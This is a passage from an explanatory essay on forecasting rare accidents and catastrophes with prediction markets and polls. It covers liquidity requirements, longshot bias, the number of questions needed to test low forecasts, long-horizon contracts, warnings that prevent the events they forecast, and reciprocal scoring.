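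According to the essay, a market needs enough liquidity to make correcting the price worth an expert's time. That amount is the profit the expert requires divided by the error in the price. Below it the price is noise, and extra trading above it adds nothing. If an engineer wants $50 for an afternoon's investigation, correcting a price of 50% that should be 60% would need about $500 of liquidity. Correcting a price of 1% that should be 0.1% would need about $5,600, because the error is only 0.9 percentage points. By this formula, a pool with enough liquidity for ordinary questions may have far too little for rare ones.

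The inflation traders had also gained experience when trading was busier, and they could check their forecasts against a new inflation figure every month. A dozen engineers forecasting accidents would have neither advantage. The essay's author admits that inflation also became steadier over the period, which made it easier to forecast.

Evidence from Polymarket is mixed. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, finds that markets with wider gaps between buying and selling prices had lower Brier scores, meaning better forecasts. Qin and Yang think that obscure markets attract specialists and put off casual gamblers. By contrast, Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) reports that Polymarket's forecasts 12 hours before settlement were better in markets with more than $1 million in trades, although those with little liquidity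 also did well.

Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, ranked Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets by volume, number of trades and number of traders. They had usable prices and outcomes for 679. Their figures imply that a week before settlement, the average gap between price and outcome was about 0.08 in roughly the busiest quarter of these markets and 0.18 in the rest. This suggests that busier markets are more accurate, but they may simply have had easier questions, which also produce small gaps. Even the quieter markets were far larger than any company's internal market.

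Heavy trading also can't supply information that traders don't have. One of the busiest markets was on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out by 28 February 2026. Seven days before that date it gave a probability of 1.9%, and it settled as yes. Another gave a 17% chance that the United States would strike Iran by the same date, which it did. These cases show that a low price in a market with a lot of money in it can reflect as little information as one in a company pool. They don't test calibration, because the researchers chose them for having missed.

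Who trades seems to matter more than how much trading there is. In a working paper on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, described in The Jerusalem Post, Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices to the right level. In a pool of 57 people, 3% is two people. A company can do better by inviting the right staff, as Koch did. On Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, the case for internal markets is that they can work with only a handful of traders if there is a market maker. That is plausible for a sales forecast, where each trader has something to gain by correcting the price. It is much less plausible for an accident priced at 1%, where the reward for correcting the price is less than a point.

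### Asking for probabilities instead

A prediction poll needs no liquidity, and nobody has to deposit 230 points to forecast 0.1%. The organisers can see how many people answered, so they can't mistake their own starting guess for a consensus. They can also see who disagrees. If four engineers say 0.1% and the one who maintains the backup system says 10%, the organisers know to talk to that engineer, while a market would show them only a single price.

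The main evidence that a poll can match a market is still the randomised trial in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, where the market beat a simple average of poll answers but lost to the best team polls. Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* adds that the teams had up to 15 members and that the researchers' formula took account of members' habits as well as their records. The trial's markets used an order book, which thin trading harms most, so the result may slightly overstate how well polls do. In the later comparison with an automated market maker, polls only tied.

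Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, used the same people for both methods, so differences between participants could not explain the results. Traders had to state their probability for an event each time they bet on it. The researchers combined these probabilities by formula, and the resulting estimates were at least as accurate as the market prices. Using the estimates and prices together was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so the traders had information that the prices did not reflect. An organisation that already runs a market could easily do the same by adding a box for the trader's own probability to the trading screen.

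In Collier's *Behind the scenes*, an interview about the Asterisk article, Schwarz says he thinks Metaculus's polls are more accurate than the big markets, though he can't prove it because the platforms ask questions of different difficulty. He adds that the polls react much more slowly. Poll members have to come back and change their answers, whereas in a market anyone who hears news first can profit from it. An organisation that wants a warning from a poll would have to prompt its members regularly to update their answers.

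A poll also doesn't increase the reward for care. Hanson's market maker pays out differences in log scores, so saying 0.1% instead of 1% when 0.1% is right has the same expected benefit, 0.67 points per 100, in the market as in a poll that uses the log score. Members of a poll don't need a deposit, but they still have almost no reason to think hard about whether the probability is 0.1% or 1%.

The most serious objection is that the winning polls relied on formulas tuned on past questions. The researchers needed records of who had forecast well in order to give those people more weight. A new pool has no such records, so it has to begin with something like the simple average, which did worse than the market. It could weight members by their results on ordinary questions, but those results may not show who is good at judging rare events.

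The choice of average matters little on ordinary questions but a lot on rare events. If five members forecast 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 70%, the mean is 52% and the median is 50%. If they forecast 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 10% for an accident, the mean is 2.3%, mostly because of the 10% forecast, and the median is 0.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 0.56%. The bank's expected loss from outages would be about four times as high using the mean as it would be using either of the other two methods.

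Past results could eventually show which method to use. If members always disagreed like this, the pool would need roughly 190 to 300 independent accident questions before log scores favoured the better of the two forecasts, 2.3% and 0.56%, by odds of 20 to 1. At 20 such questions a quarter, that would take two and a half to four years.

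## Do forecasts of a few per cent or less come true as often as they should?

Checking whether 1% forecasts are well calibrated takes many more questions than checking 40% forecasts, because nearly every question forecast at 1% settles as "no" whether the true chance was 3%, 1% or 0.1%.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a pool has settled N independent questions and none of the events happened. If each event had probability p, the chance of this was (1 − p)ᴺ. By the usual 95% standard, we can rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%. For small probabilities, this leaves every value up to about 3/N. After 100 questions without an event, the true rate may still be about 3%.

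The table shows how many questions without an event a pool needs to rule out a given probability, and how long that takes at 20 questions a quarter.

| Probability to rule out | Questions without an event | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 299 | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 37 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 374 |

These are best cases, because even if the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance of at least one event among 299 questions. With even one event, we could not rule out a rate of 1%.

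For a company, the more dangerous error is a pool that forecasts 0.1% when the true chance is 1%. Over 100 such questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens and a 37% chance that exactly one does. Members can put a single event down to bad luck, since at least one would happen about 10% of the time even if 0.1% were right. The record clearly contradicts the forecasts only if two or more events happen, which has a 26% chance.

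Scoring the forecasts doesn't solve the problem. If an event has a probability of q, a forecast of f has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (f − q)². The first term is the same for every forecaster, so if the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% scores only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 worse on average than a forecast of 0.1%. One event among 100 questions raises either forecaster's average score by nearly 0.01, more than 100 times that difference.

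Over a set of questions, the forecast closer to the observed frequency gets the better Brier score, so a forecast of 0.1% on every question beats 1% when fewer than 0.55% of the events happen. With 181 questions, 0.1% scores better if no event happens, and 1% scores better if at least one does. Whichever forecast is right, the other scores better about one time in six.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the bank asks about long outages at 10 branches in each of 30 quarters, making 300 questions. If long outages happen only when a supplier shared by all 10 branches fails, the branches go down together and the 300 questions are in effect only 30. A record with no outages then rules out only probabilities above about 10%. Repeated forecasts on one question add even less, because a year of daily prices can be checked against only one outcome.

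The organisers could instead ask how long the year's worst outage will last, and have members spread their probability over all the possible lengths. Every year would then give a result, but forecasts of the longest outages would remain hard to test. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier and log scores, reward honest forecasts. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, point out that no proper rule can distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong about the extremes, and prove that combining several rules doesn't help. A forecaster who is badly wrong about outages longer than a week can score almost as well on average as one who is right, because such outages are rare.

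Allen and colleagues propose checking whether outages pass a high threshold, such as 24 hours, as often as forecast, and whether those that pass it last as long as forecast. A forecaster can pass both checks and still be wrong every time. In one of their examples, the forecaster randomly states either half or 1.5 times the true probability of an extreme value, and the errors cancel out, so the forecasts look right overall.

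### Why low prices may be too high

Charles Manski's explanation of longshot bias depends only on traders' budgets. Suppose all members have the same number of points and stake everything on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of 0.04, a point buys 25 contracts, but a seller must put up 0.96 points per contract, so a point covers only about one. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, calculate that each buyer therefore trades 24 times as many contracts as each seller. Supply and demand balance only when there are 24 sellers for every buyer, so the price sits at the 96th percentile of members' beliefs.

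More generally, the price p equals the share of members who think the chance is higher than p. The average belief is lowest, at p × p, if these buyers put the chance barely above p and everyone else puts it at zero. It is highest, at p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p², if the buyers are certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the chance just under p. At a price of 1%, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.99%, so the price could be up to 100 times the average belief but no less than about half of it.

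Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that whether traders bet this way is an empirical question, and that in a broader class of models the bias is generally quite small. Traders might instead follow the Kelly criterion, under which a trader with w points who gives the event probability e buys w(e − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts at price p, or sells if the number is negative. If everyone has the same balance, purchases and sales cancel out exactly when p is the average of the members' beliefs.

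The rule members use to choose their stakes greatly affects the price when one of them disagrees with the rest. Suppose ten members have equal balances, and nine put the chance of an accident at 0.1% while the tenth puts it at 10%. If they all stake everything, the price settles at 10%, because at that price the tenth member can buy exactly as many contracts as the other nine can sell. If they all follow the Kelly criterion, as in the model that Wolfers and Zitzewitz favour, it settles at 1.09%, which is still about ten times what most members believe. The higher price is useful if the tenth member knows more about the risk, perhaps because he maintains the backup system, but misleading if he always expects the worst.

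Trading costs can also push low prices up. In an example from Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the true chance is 3%, and a dealer whose costs are 1 cent per contract offers to buy at 2 cents and sell at 4. Traders also have costs of 1 cent, so only people who put the chance above 5% will buy, and only people who put it below 1% will sell. The buyers have overestimated the chance by a factor of at least 1.67, and the sellers have underestimated it by a factor of at least 3. Since smaller errors are probably more common, there will be more buyers than sellers and the price will drift up. If the true chance were 1%, the dealer would offer nothing for a contract, and nobody could gain by selling.

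Waiting for settlement has a similar effect. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, model traders who value a payment at settlement less than the same payment today. Suppose a trader values a point at settlement at 0.91 points now. To sell a contract at 0.05, she must put up 0.95 points for a return worth at most 0.91 to her, so she won't sell even if she is certain the event won't happen. The same is true at any price below about 0.09. A buyer at 0.05 only needs to believe that the chance is above 5.5%. Low prices rise more when the settlement date is further off.

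Members of a play-money pool lose no interest on their points, but a year-long accident contract still locks up their deposits. The organisers could make up for this at no cost by paying interest in points they create, though this may not be enough. On some Polymarket events, a trader who sells several outcomes that can't all happen needs only one deposit to cover them, so betting against unlikely outcomes ties up less money. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) found that buyers of cheap contracts lost no less on these events than elsewhere, so the size of the deposit can't be the whole explanation for their losses.

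People may also misjudge small probabilities. Page and Clemen cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people give small probabilities too much weight when they make decisions. Page and Clemen also describe evidence that people start from equal probabilities for all the listed answers and adjust too little. If a pool offers five answers for the cause of the bank's worst failure this year (a power cut, a cyberattack, a software fault, a staff error, or no failure), a member who starts from equal odds gives the four kinds of failure a combined 80%. The same member would start at 50% if asked only whether there will be a serious failure.

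Errors near zero are also lopsided, because a forecast can be far too high but only slightly too low. If the true chance is 0.1% and two engineers are each wrong by a factor of ten, saying 1% and 0.01%, their average is about 0.5%, five times too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reviews this effect and the usual remedy, a formula like the Good Judgment Project's that multiplies the log odds of each forecast by a constant fitted to past results. A constant above 1 makes forecasts more extreme, and one below 1 pulls them towards 50%. In the project's data, the best constant was usually above 1 but sometimes below it, and it was smaller for experts than for other forecasters.

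A constant that is nearly right for ordinary questions can be very wrong for rare ones:

| Constant | A forecast of 40% becomes | A forecast of 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 38% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 0.1% |

A pool could fit the constant on hundreds of ordinary questions and still not know whether its 1% forecasts should be 0.1% or 2.5%.

The answer scale can also cause errors. Kalshi's prices run from 1 to 99 cents in whole cents, so a contract on an event with a 0.1% chance can't trade at less than ten times its value. In a poll that accepts only whole percentages, a member who believes 0.1% has to choose between 0% and 1%, and under the log score 0% is too risky for an honest member. To distinguish 1% from 0.1%, a pool has to accept answers below 1%, either as decimals or as odds such as 1 in 1,000.

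### What the large public records show

Most of the large records come from real-money betting. The best-known is from horse racing, where Wolfers and Zitzewitz show data on more than 5 million starts in US races between 1992 and 2002. Bettors overestimated the chances of unlikely winners, especially horses priced below 5%. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites research that found the reverse in betting on baseball and ice hockey, where favourites were overpriced.

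Studies of the small Iowa market disagree. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that contracts priced between 20 and 30 cents were overpriced, while a later study by Berg and Rietz found no longshot bias.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected prices from the prediction market Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They kept contracts that had been open for at least 24 hours and had at least $1,000 in trades, which left 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events. For each contract, they recorded the last price and any prices at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days. Counting the "yes" and "no" sides separately, they had 313,972 prices, of which 106,209 were between 1 and 10 cents.

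People who bought Kalshi contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. At a 60% loss, contracts that cost 5 cents on average pay out only about 2% of the time. Fees explain little of this. Kalshi charged them only to people who accepted someone else's offer, and on a cheap contract they came to just under 7% of the stake before rounding. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overstate small probabilities. The 1-cent minimum price probably adds to the losses too, because people who buy a hopeless contract at that price lose their whole stake.

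Traders may also prefer to bet that something will happen. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026), which analyses 41.6 million Kalshi trades, shows that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle as "no". Markets on rare accidents are of this kind. An organisation could check for the effect by offering half its members a contract that pays if the accident happens and the other half one that pays if it doesn't, then comparing the two prices.

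The Kalshi prices are less relevant to accidents than their number suggests. About 19,000 of the 46,282 contracts have a price only for the day they closed, and these are typically about the next day's top temperature in a city. A price of 2 cents on such a contract usually means that the weather forecast has nearly ruled out the outcome. The 106,209 low prices also come from at most 12,403 events, and many are for the same contract on different days.

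Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe show how much this kind of overlap can matter. They studied Polymarket from November 2022 to March 2026, where traders made 100.7 million purchases below 10 cents in 576,084 markets that had settled. Polymarket groups related markets under one heading, such as a separate market for each candidate in an election. The researchers worked out what buyers would have earned by holding their contracts until settlement, and averaged the results in three ways:

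| What counts equally | Gain or loss per dollar | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every market | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Every group of related markets | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

In the same purchases, unlikely outcomes were overpriced or underpriced depending on how the returns were averaged. Counting every market separately gives more weight to groups with many markets, which tended to have worse returns on cheap contracts, although returns didn't fall steadily as groups got bigger. Groups that attracted the most spending on cheap contracts also did worse, which explains the second row. A company pool that listed twenty ways for a data centre to fail would also have to choose how to average the results when it checked its record.

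The average percentage return can also be negative even when contracts pay out more often, on average, than their prices imply. Suppose one contract costs 5 cents and pays out 6% of the time, and another costs half a cent and never pays. The average return is a loss of 40%, but on average the contracts pay out 0.25 percentage points more often than their prices imply. On Polymarket, too, when every market counted equally, buyers lost 6.3%, yet contracts paid out 0.24 points more often than their prices implied. An organisation that wants to know the level of a risk should look at both figures.

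The results for pooled purchases imply that the average cheap contract cost about 1.2 cents and paid out about 1.0% of the time. Those prices were quite accurate, and the sample is the largest anywhere near the range an accident pool would need. However, the 95% interval corresponds to a payout rate between 0.6% and 1.3%. The true rate is uncertain by a factor of two, even with 100.7 million purchases, because so much of the money went on a limited number of events.

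Sports and cryptocurrency made up 87% of the markets with cheap purchases, and they are a poor guide to accidents. In sports, buyers of cheap contracts made a profit, though it wasn't statistically significant. In politics, which has more one-off events, they lost 16% when markets were weighted equally and 46% when markets were weighted by dollars spent. In technology, they lost about 20% by either method, but the interval for the dollar-weighted estimate included zero.

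At Google, experienced traders gradually corrected the optimism bias. Longshot bias on Polymarket seems harder to remove, as Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on cheap contracts at every level of trading experience. The 10% of accounts with the strongest habit of buying these contracts made 27% of the next month's cheap purchases and earned about the same returns as other buyers. Removing a few habitual gamblers from a pool therefore probably wouldn't eliminate the bias.

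### Forecasts made long before the event

Most accident questions would run for months or a year, and prices tend to be less accurate further from settlement. To test their theory about waiting, Page and Clemen examined 1,787 markets that lasted more than a month, with over 500,000 transactions. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to settlement. Further from settlement, unlikely events were overpriced and likely ones underpriced. They found that only traders who didn't mind waiting for their money could profit from the error, which helps explain why it persisted.

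The larger study of Kalshi and Polymarket in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* finds a similar pattern. It estimates how much to multiply the log odds of a price to match how often events happened, the same kind of correction that Han and Budescu describe. Averaged across subjects and trade sizes on Kalshi, the multiplier rises from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 more than a month before. For political contracts more than a month from settlement, it is 1.73. If there were no other error, a political contract priced at 10 cents that far ahead would have a true chance of about 2%.

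Applying the same constant to a price of 1% would give 0.035%, but the study left out all prices below 5 cents, so it can't support a correction there. The error can also change direction, as it does in weather contracts. In the last hour their constant is 0.69, so a price of 10% would imply a true chance of about 18%, while more than a month ahead it is 1.37. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that weather contracts have larger calibration errors than Polymarket's other main categories. A pool that corrected every low forecast with the same constant could make some of them worse.

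### Forecasters who said "never"

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers made the opposite mistake of being too sure that unlikely things wouldn't happen. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average, the forecasters were very well calibrated: they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. But in 7.8% of forecasts, or about 38,600, they gave one outcome a probability of 100% and were right only 84% of the time. So in about one in six of these forecasts, something happened that they had given no chance. Forecasts made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time.

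The choice of questions exaggerates this error. IARPA avoided questions it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of coming true, because it considered them too easy. Someone who answered 0% to one of the remaining questions was disagreeing with the people who had picked it for being uncertain. The same person might do much better on a list of ordinary accident questions. There were also more than 1,400 forecasts per question on average, so a few surprising outcomes could account for many of the failures.

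A pool of overconfident people isn't necessarily overconfident. If nine members say 0% and one says 20%, their average is 2%, and it would be zero only if all ten said 0%. The median is still 0%, though, so a poll that reports the median would repeat the error. Training also reduced overconfidence. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of lessons on probability and compared confidence with accuracy over the following year. Among people working alone, confidence exceeded accuracy by 2.0 points with training and 4.3 without. In teams, the gap was 0.7 points with training and 2.8 without. These figures don't show whether training helps people tell 1% from 0.1%, because the competition rarely required that distinction.

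Metaculus and Manifold have large public records, but the 64 questions used to compare them directly are far too few to test low forecasts. If all 64 had been about events with a 1% chance, we would expect only 0.64 of those events to happen on average.

### Odds or percentages?

How an organisation asks about a rare event can change the answer far more than any of these biases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which, from June to October 2022, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of global catastrophes. The researchers also surveyed the public about human extinction. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they showed people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

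Both groups were judging the same event, so at least one of these medians is far off. Most of the respondents probably had no number in mind and guessed from the question which numbers were reasonable. People usually see percentages used for things like elections, where the figures are between 5% and 95%, and odds of 1 in a million used for things like lotteries.

The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. One reader who discussed the announcement thought the examples of tiny probabilities had mattered most, while another thought that asking for odds would be enough. The first suggested testing this by showing one group rare events written as percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and another group common events written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die.

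An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking in a personal capacity, thought that the wording had probably affected the tournament's own participants less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The employee also said that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied". The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much smaller the effect would be. On a logarithmic scale, an effect one-tenth the size of the public's would still change a forecast almost fourfold, and an effect half the size would change it by a factor of nearly 900.

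Engineers know more about their own payment system than the public knows about extinction, so their answers should depend less on how the question is worded. An organisation can easily check this by asking a random half of the pool for percentages and the other half for odds. If the two medians are 1% and 1 in 1,000, the pool has no settled view of how likely the event is. It may still rank hazards correctly, because a change of wording that divides every answer by ten doesn't change their order.

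The tournament's settled questions can't show which wording produces better estimates of rare events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later analysis by the same institute, reports that simple rules did well on these questions, partly because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat a rule of predicting no change.

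### The missing record from closed pools

No closed, play-money pool has published a record with enough rare events to test its low forecasts. The finding that unlikely outcomes were underpriced at Google comes from a line fitted across all its prices, and the ICPM's group of lowest forecasts contained 33 questions and one event. Even if all 270 markets in the Google study had been about accidents and none had happened, there would have been too few markets to rule out a 1% chance, which takes 299 questions. Koch ran enough markets, but most were on economic figures that its organisers had divided into fairly even ranges. Google's second market may have settled many more unlikely questions by now, but its published calibration chart covers only 200 questions of all kinds.

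Christiansen (2007) comes closest to a favourable result. He ran a series of small markets in the summer of 2006 with no reward for trading, and found them very well calibrated and very efficient at predicting small probabilities, even though more than half the traders rarely traded. This is encouraging for a pool with few members and no prizes. But one summer of small markets probably did not produce hundreds of independent questions about rare events, and he also found that manipulation occasionally worked in the very smallest markets.

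If an organisation has no record of its own, halving every low price, a correction taken from the public markets, could easily be a mistake. Staff optimism may already have pushed the pool's prices too low, whereas public bettors on politics have no similar reason to play down the risk.

Several organisations could build a usable record faster by combining their results. If ten of them each settled 80 independent accident questions a year, they would reach 2,995 questions in less than four years, instead of the 37 one would need alone. They would have to word their questions the same way and share figures about their own failures, which most of them would prefer to keep private.

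## What changes when the event being forecast is a catastrophe?

Even if ten organisations combined their results, their records would come from accidents that left people to settle the questions and collect their points, whereas a catastrophe may leave nobody to do either. It may also be too far in the future for anyone to tie up points on it. Managers may prevent it by acting on the forecast, and staff may be afraid to forecast it honestly.

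### When nobody can collect

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. In one example, a manager asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. If the firm fails, there will be no payment, so the employee does best by answering zero, whatever she believes. Experts asked about a catastrophic pandemic have just as little reason to care about a reward they would receive after it.

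Trading doesn't solve this. A member who sells 100 contracts on the bank's collapse at 0.01 receives 1 point. If the bank survives, she keeps the point, and if it collapses, nobody is left to collect the 100 points she owes. She gains by selling at any price above zero, even if she thinks a collapse is likely.

The problem is smaller if the pool might survive the disaster. Let q be the probability of the disaster and s the chance that, after it, the pool still pays out and members still care about their points. Someone who buys a contract at price p gains 1 − p with probability qs and loses p with probability 1 − q. In the remaining cases, her points are worthless whether or not she bought it. She breaks even when p = qs/(1 − q + qs), which is close to qs for a rare event. If she thinks the disaster has a 1% chance, her break-even price is about 0.9% when s is 90%, 0.5% when s is 50% and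 0.1% when s is 10%.

For most accidents s is close to 100%. A bank and its pool would both survive a 24-hour card outage, for example. *futarchy xrisks and near misses*, an essay on governing by prediction market, argues that people would survive many of the disasters that threaten humanity, and that others, such as a nuclear winter, would take time to kill everyone. Its author thinks the bigger problem is that people are irrational about such risks and that markets can do little to correct this.

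A company's pool can disappear in a much smaller disaster than a public market can. New managers might close it after a serious accident, or lawyers might freeze its records. The organisers can raise s by having an outside body hold the balances and award the prizes.

Limiting a pool's questions to disasters it would survive would leave out most of the expected harm from some hazards. The severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, reports that under this pattern, most of the expected harm from wars and earthquakes comes from extreme events that would kill most people on Earth.

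Another approach is to give the pessimist points now, which she repays with interest if the disaster hasn't happened by a deadline. If she puts the chance at 10%, she breaks even by repaying 111 points for every 100. At 1% she breaks even at 101, and a difference of one point is hard to detect when people also disagree about how much interest a loan should carry. The points are also no use to her unless she can win something with them before the deadline.

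### Points tied up for years

In the spring of 2025, Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return by the end of the year traded at about 3%. Few traders can have thought the chance was that high. But a seller had to put up 97 cents to gain 3 cents when the contract settled as no about nine months later. That is a return of roughly 4% a year, about what US Treasury bills paid, so traders had little reason to correct the price.

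The effect is much larger over five years. A member who sells at 1% puts up 0.99 points to gain 0.01, a return of about 0.2% a year. Suppose she could earn 10% a year on ordinary questions, turning each point into 1.61 over the five years. If she puts the chance of the disaster at 1%, selling beats ordinary questions only at prices above 39%, and buying beats them only below 0.6%. At any price in between, she would do better elsewhere, so a price that an enthusiast has pushed up to 5% could stay there for years.

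If the organisers paid 10% a year in interest on locked-up points, the same member would sell at any price above 1% and buy at any price below it. The rate is hard to choose because the best forecasters can earn the most elsewhere. A rate high enough for an average member may still give the best forecasters no reason to trade.

The organisers could also lend members their deposits back. If the pool lends a member 90% of the 99 points she put up to sell 100 contracts, she has only 9.9 points locked up, and her 1-point gain is a return of about 10% over five years instead of 1%. But if the disaster happens, she owes the pool 89.1 points, which she may have lost on other bets. A member who can't be made to repay has a reason to sell at too low a price, so generous lending may make prices too low instead of too high.

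Asking a new question every quarter would free the points sooner. But a 1% risk over five years is only about 0.05% per quarter, which is harder to estimate and check. Members of a prediction poll would still wait five years for their scores, and many would have left by then.

### Warnings that people heed

If the engineer's trade persuades the bank to replace its backup system, there will probably be no outage. She will then lose her 3.1 points and her record will get slightly worse, even though her warning was right. The same thing happened to Google's traders when their bets against a senior hire led managers to change the search.

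When people act to prevent the failures a pool forecasts, a useful pool can look badly calibrated over many questions. Suppose it gives each of 100 systems a 5% chance of failing, and the company's repairs cut each risk to 1%. About one system fails instead of five, so the pool seems to have overstated the risk fivefold. Similar action may have prevented some of the events that the ICPM overpriced, in which case its traders judged better than its record suggests.

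Traders who expect a response will also change their bets. Suppose the bank replaces the backup system whenever the price reaches 3%. Any price below 3% is too low because the risk without a replacement is 5%, and any price of 3% or more is too high because the replacement cuts the risk to 1%. The price will probably stall just under 3%, so the bank won't replace the system. The bank could avoid some of this by not announcing a threshold.

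An organisation can instead ask for the probability of a disaster if it takes no new measures. If it does take measures, the pool cancels the contract and refunds everyone's points. The engineer then loses no points when managers act on her warning, but she gains points only if they ignore it and the outage happens.

The price of such a contract can also mislead managers. Suppose the backup system is equally likely to be sound, with a 0.5% risk of an outage, or faulty, with a 9.5% risk. If the bank did nothing in either case, the overall risk would be 5%. But if managers notice and repair 80% of faults, the system is probably sound when they take no new measures, and the risk of an outage in those cases is only 2%. Traders who understand this will price the contract at 2%, and managers may conclude that doing nothing is safer than it is.

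*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with mask mandates. A forecaster may think masks save lives and still predict more COVID-19 deaths if the government requires them, because governments are more likely to do so when deaths are high. The paper recommends asking what would happen if the policy started immediately and everything else stayed the same. Managers want this question answered, but nobody can settle it by waiting, because only the outcome with the policy or the outcome without it will ever be observable.

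If managers ignored some warnings at random, forecasters could learn what happens without a repair. A company might accept that risk for minor faults at its branches, but it would be unlikely to accept it for a possible disaster.

### Staff who are afraid to speak

The members who know most about a possible disaster may have the most to lose by forecasting it. If only three people understand the backup system, a username won't hide which of them keeps buying outage contracts. Managers may be uneasy too, because a recorded forecast giving an accident a 5% chance would be awkward evidence in court if the accident happened.

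Evidence on whether incentives make people more candid comes mainly from surveys. Lehmann describes an experiment with peer betting, in which people's rewards depend on how their answers compare with other people's. With peer betting, 10% more people admitted breaking safety guidance on infectious disease. In another study, researchers asked psychologists about questionable research practices. Telling some of them that the scoring system rewarded honesty slightly increased the number of admissions. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers paid the rewards to charities on the psychologists' behalf. A pool could use the same method to give prizes without knowing who won them.

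These effects are fairly small, and they come from surveys in which people told strangers about their own past behaviour, not from employees forecasting a disaster to their own employer. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation is a closer model. American pilots and air traffic controllers use it to report hazards and their own mistakes, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports with the regulator. An outside body could do the same for a forecasting pool, and could also ask a trader privately why she had moved a price, which would be impossible if traders were fully anonymous.

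Some staff may have reasons to make a disaster look likelier. A safety team that wants a bigger budget, or someone with a grudge, can push up a low price with little play money. Others may sincerely underrate the danger, as Google's traders underrated delays. *Crowds Believe in You* found an optimism bias of between 2.2 and 5.7 percentage points across its checks, and a bias of that size would be larger than most of the probabilities being forecast.

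### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues propose for questions that nobody can settle, avoids both the missing payment and the long wait. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, then reward each person for being close to the other team's median forecast. The organisers can score everyone within days, whether or not the disaster ever happens.

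The method depends on people expecting each other to try. In the researchers' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do the modelling regardless, they can win only by doing it too. This assumes that people who do the modelling reach the same answer.

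Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first had no reward for accuracy, the second competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, and the third competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. In the table, errors are relative to the average of the unrewarded group, so more negative numbers are better.

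| Group | People | Median error | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | -0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | -0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Scored on the outcome | 423 | -0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | -0.87 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on the outcome by this measure and slightly worse by a second one, which used the whole range of each person's forecasts. But Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite a test of the proposed method. The participants were predicting the answers of a panel they had good reason to think knew more than they did. Members of two equal teams would have less reason to treat each other's answers as a stand-in for the truth.

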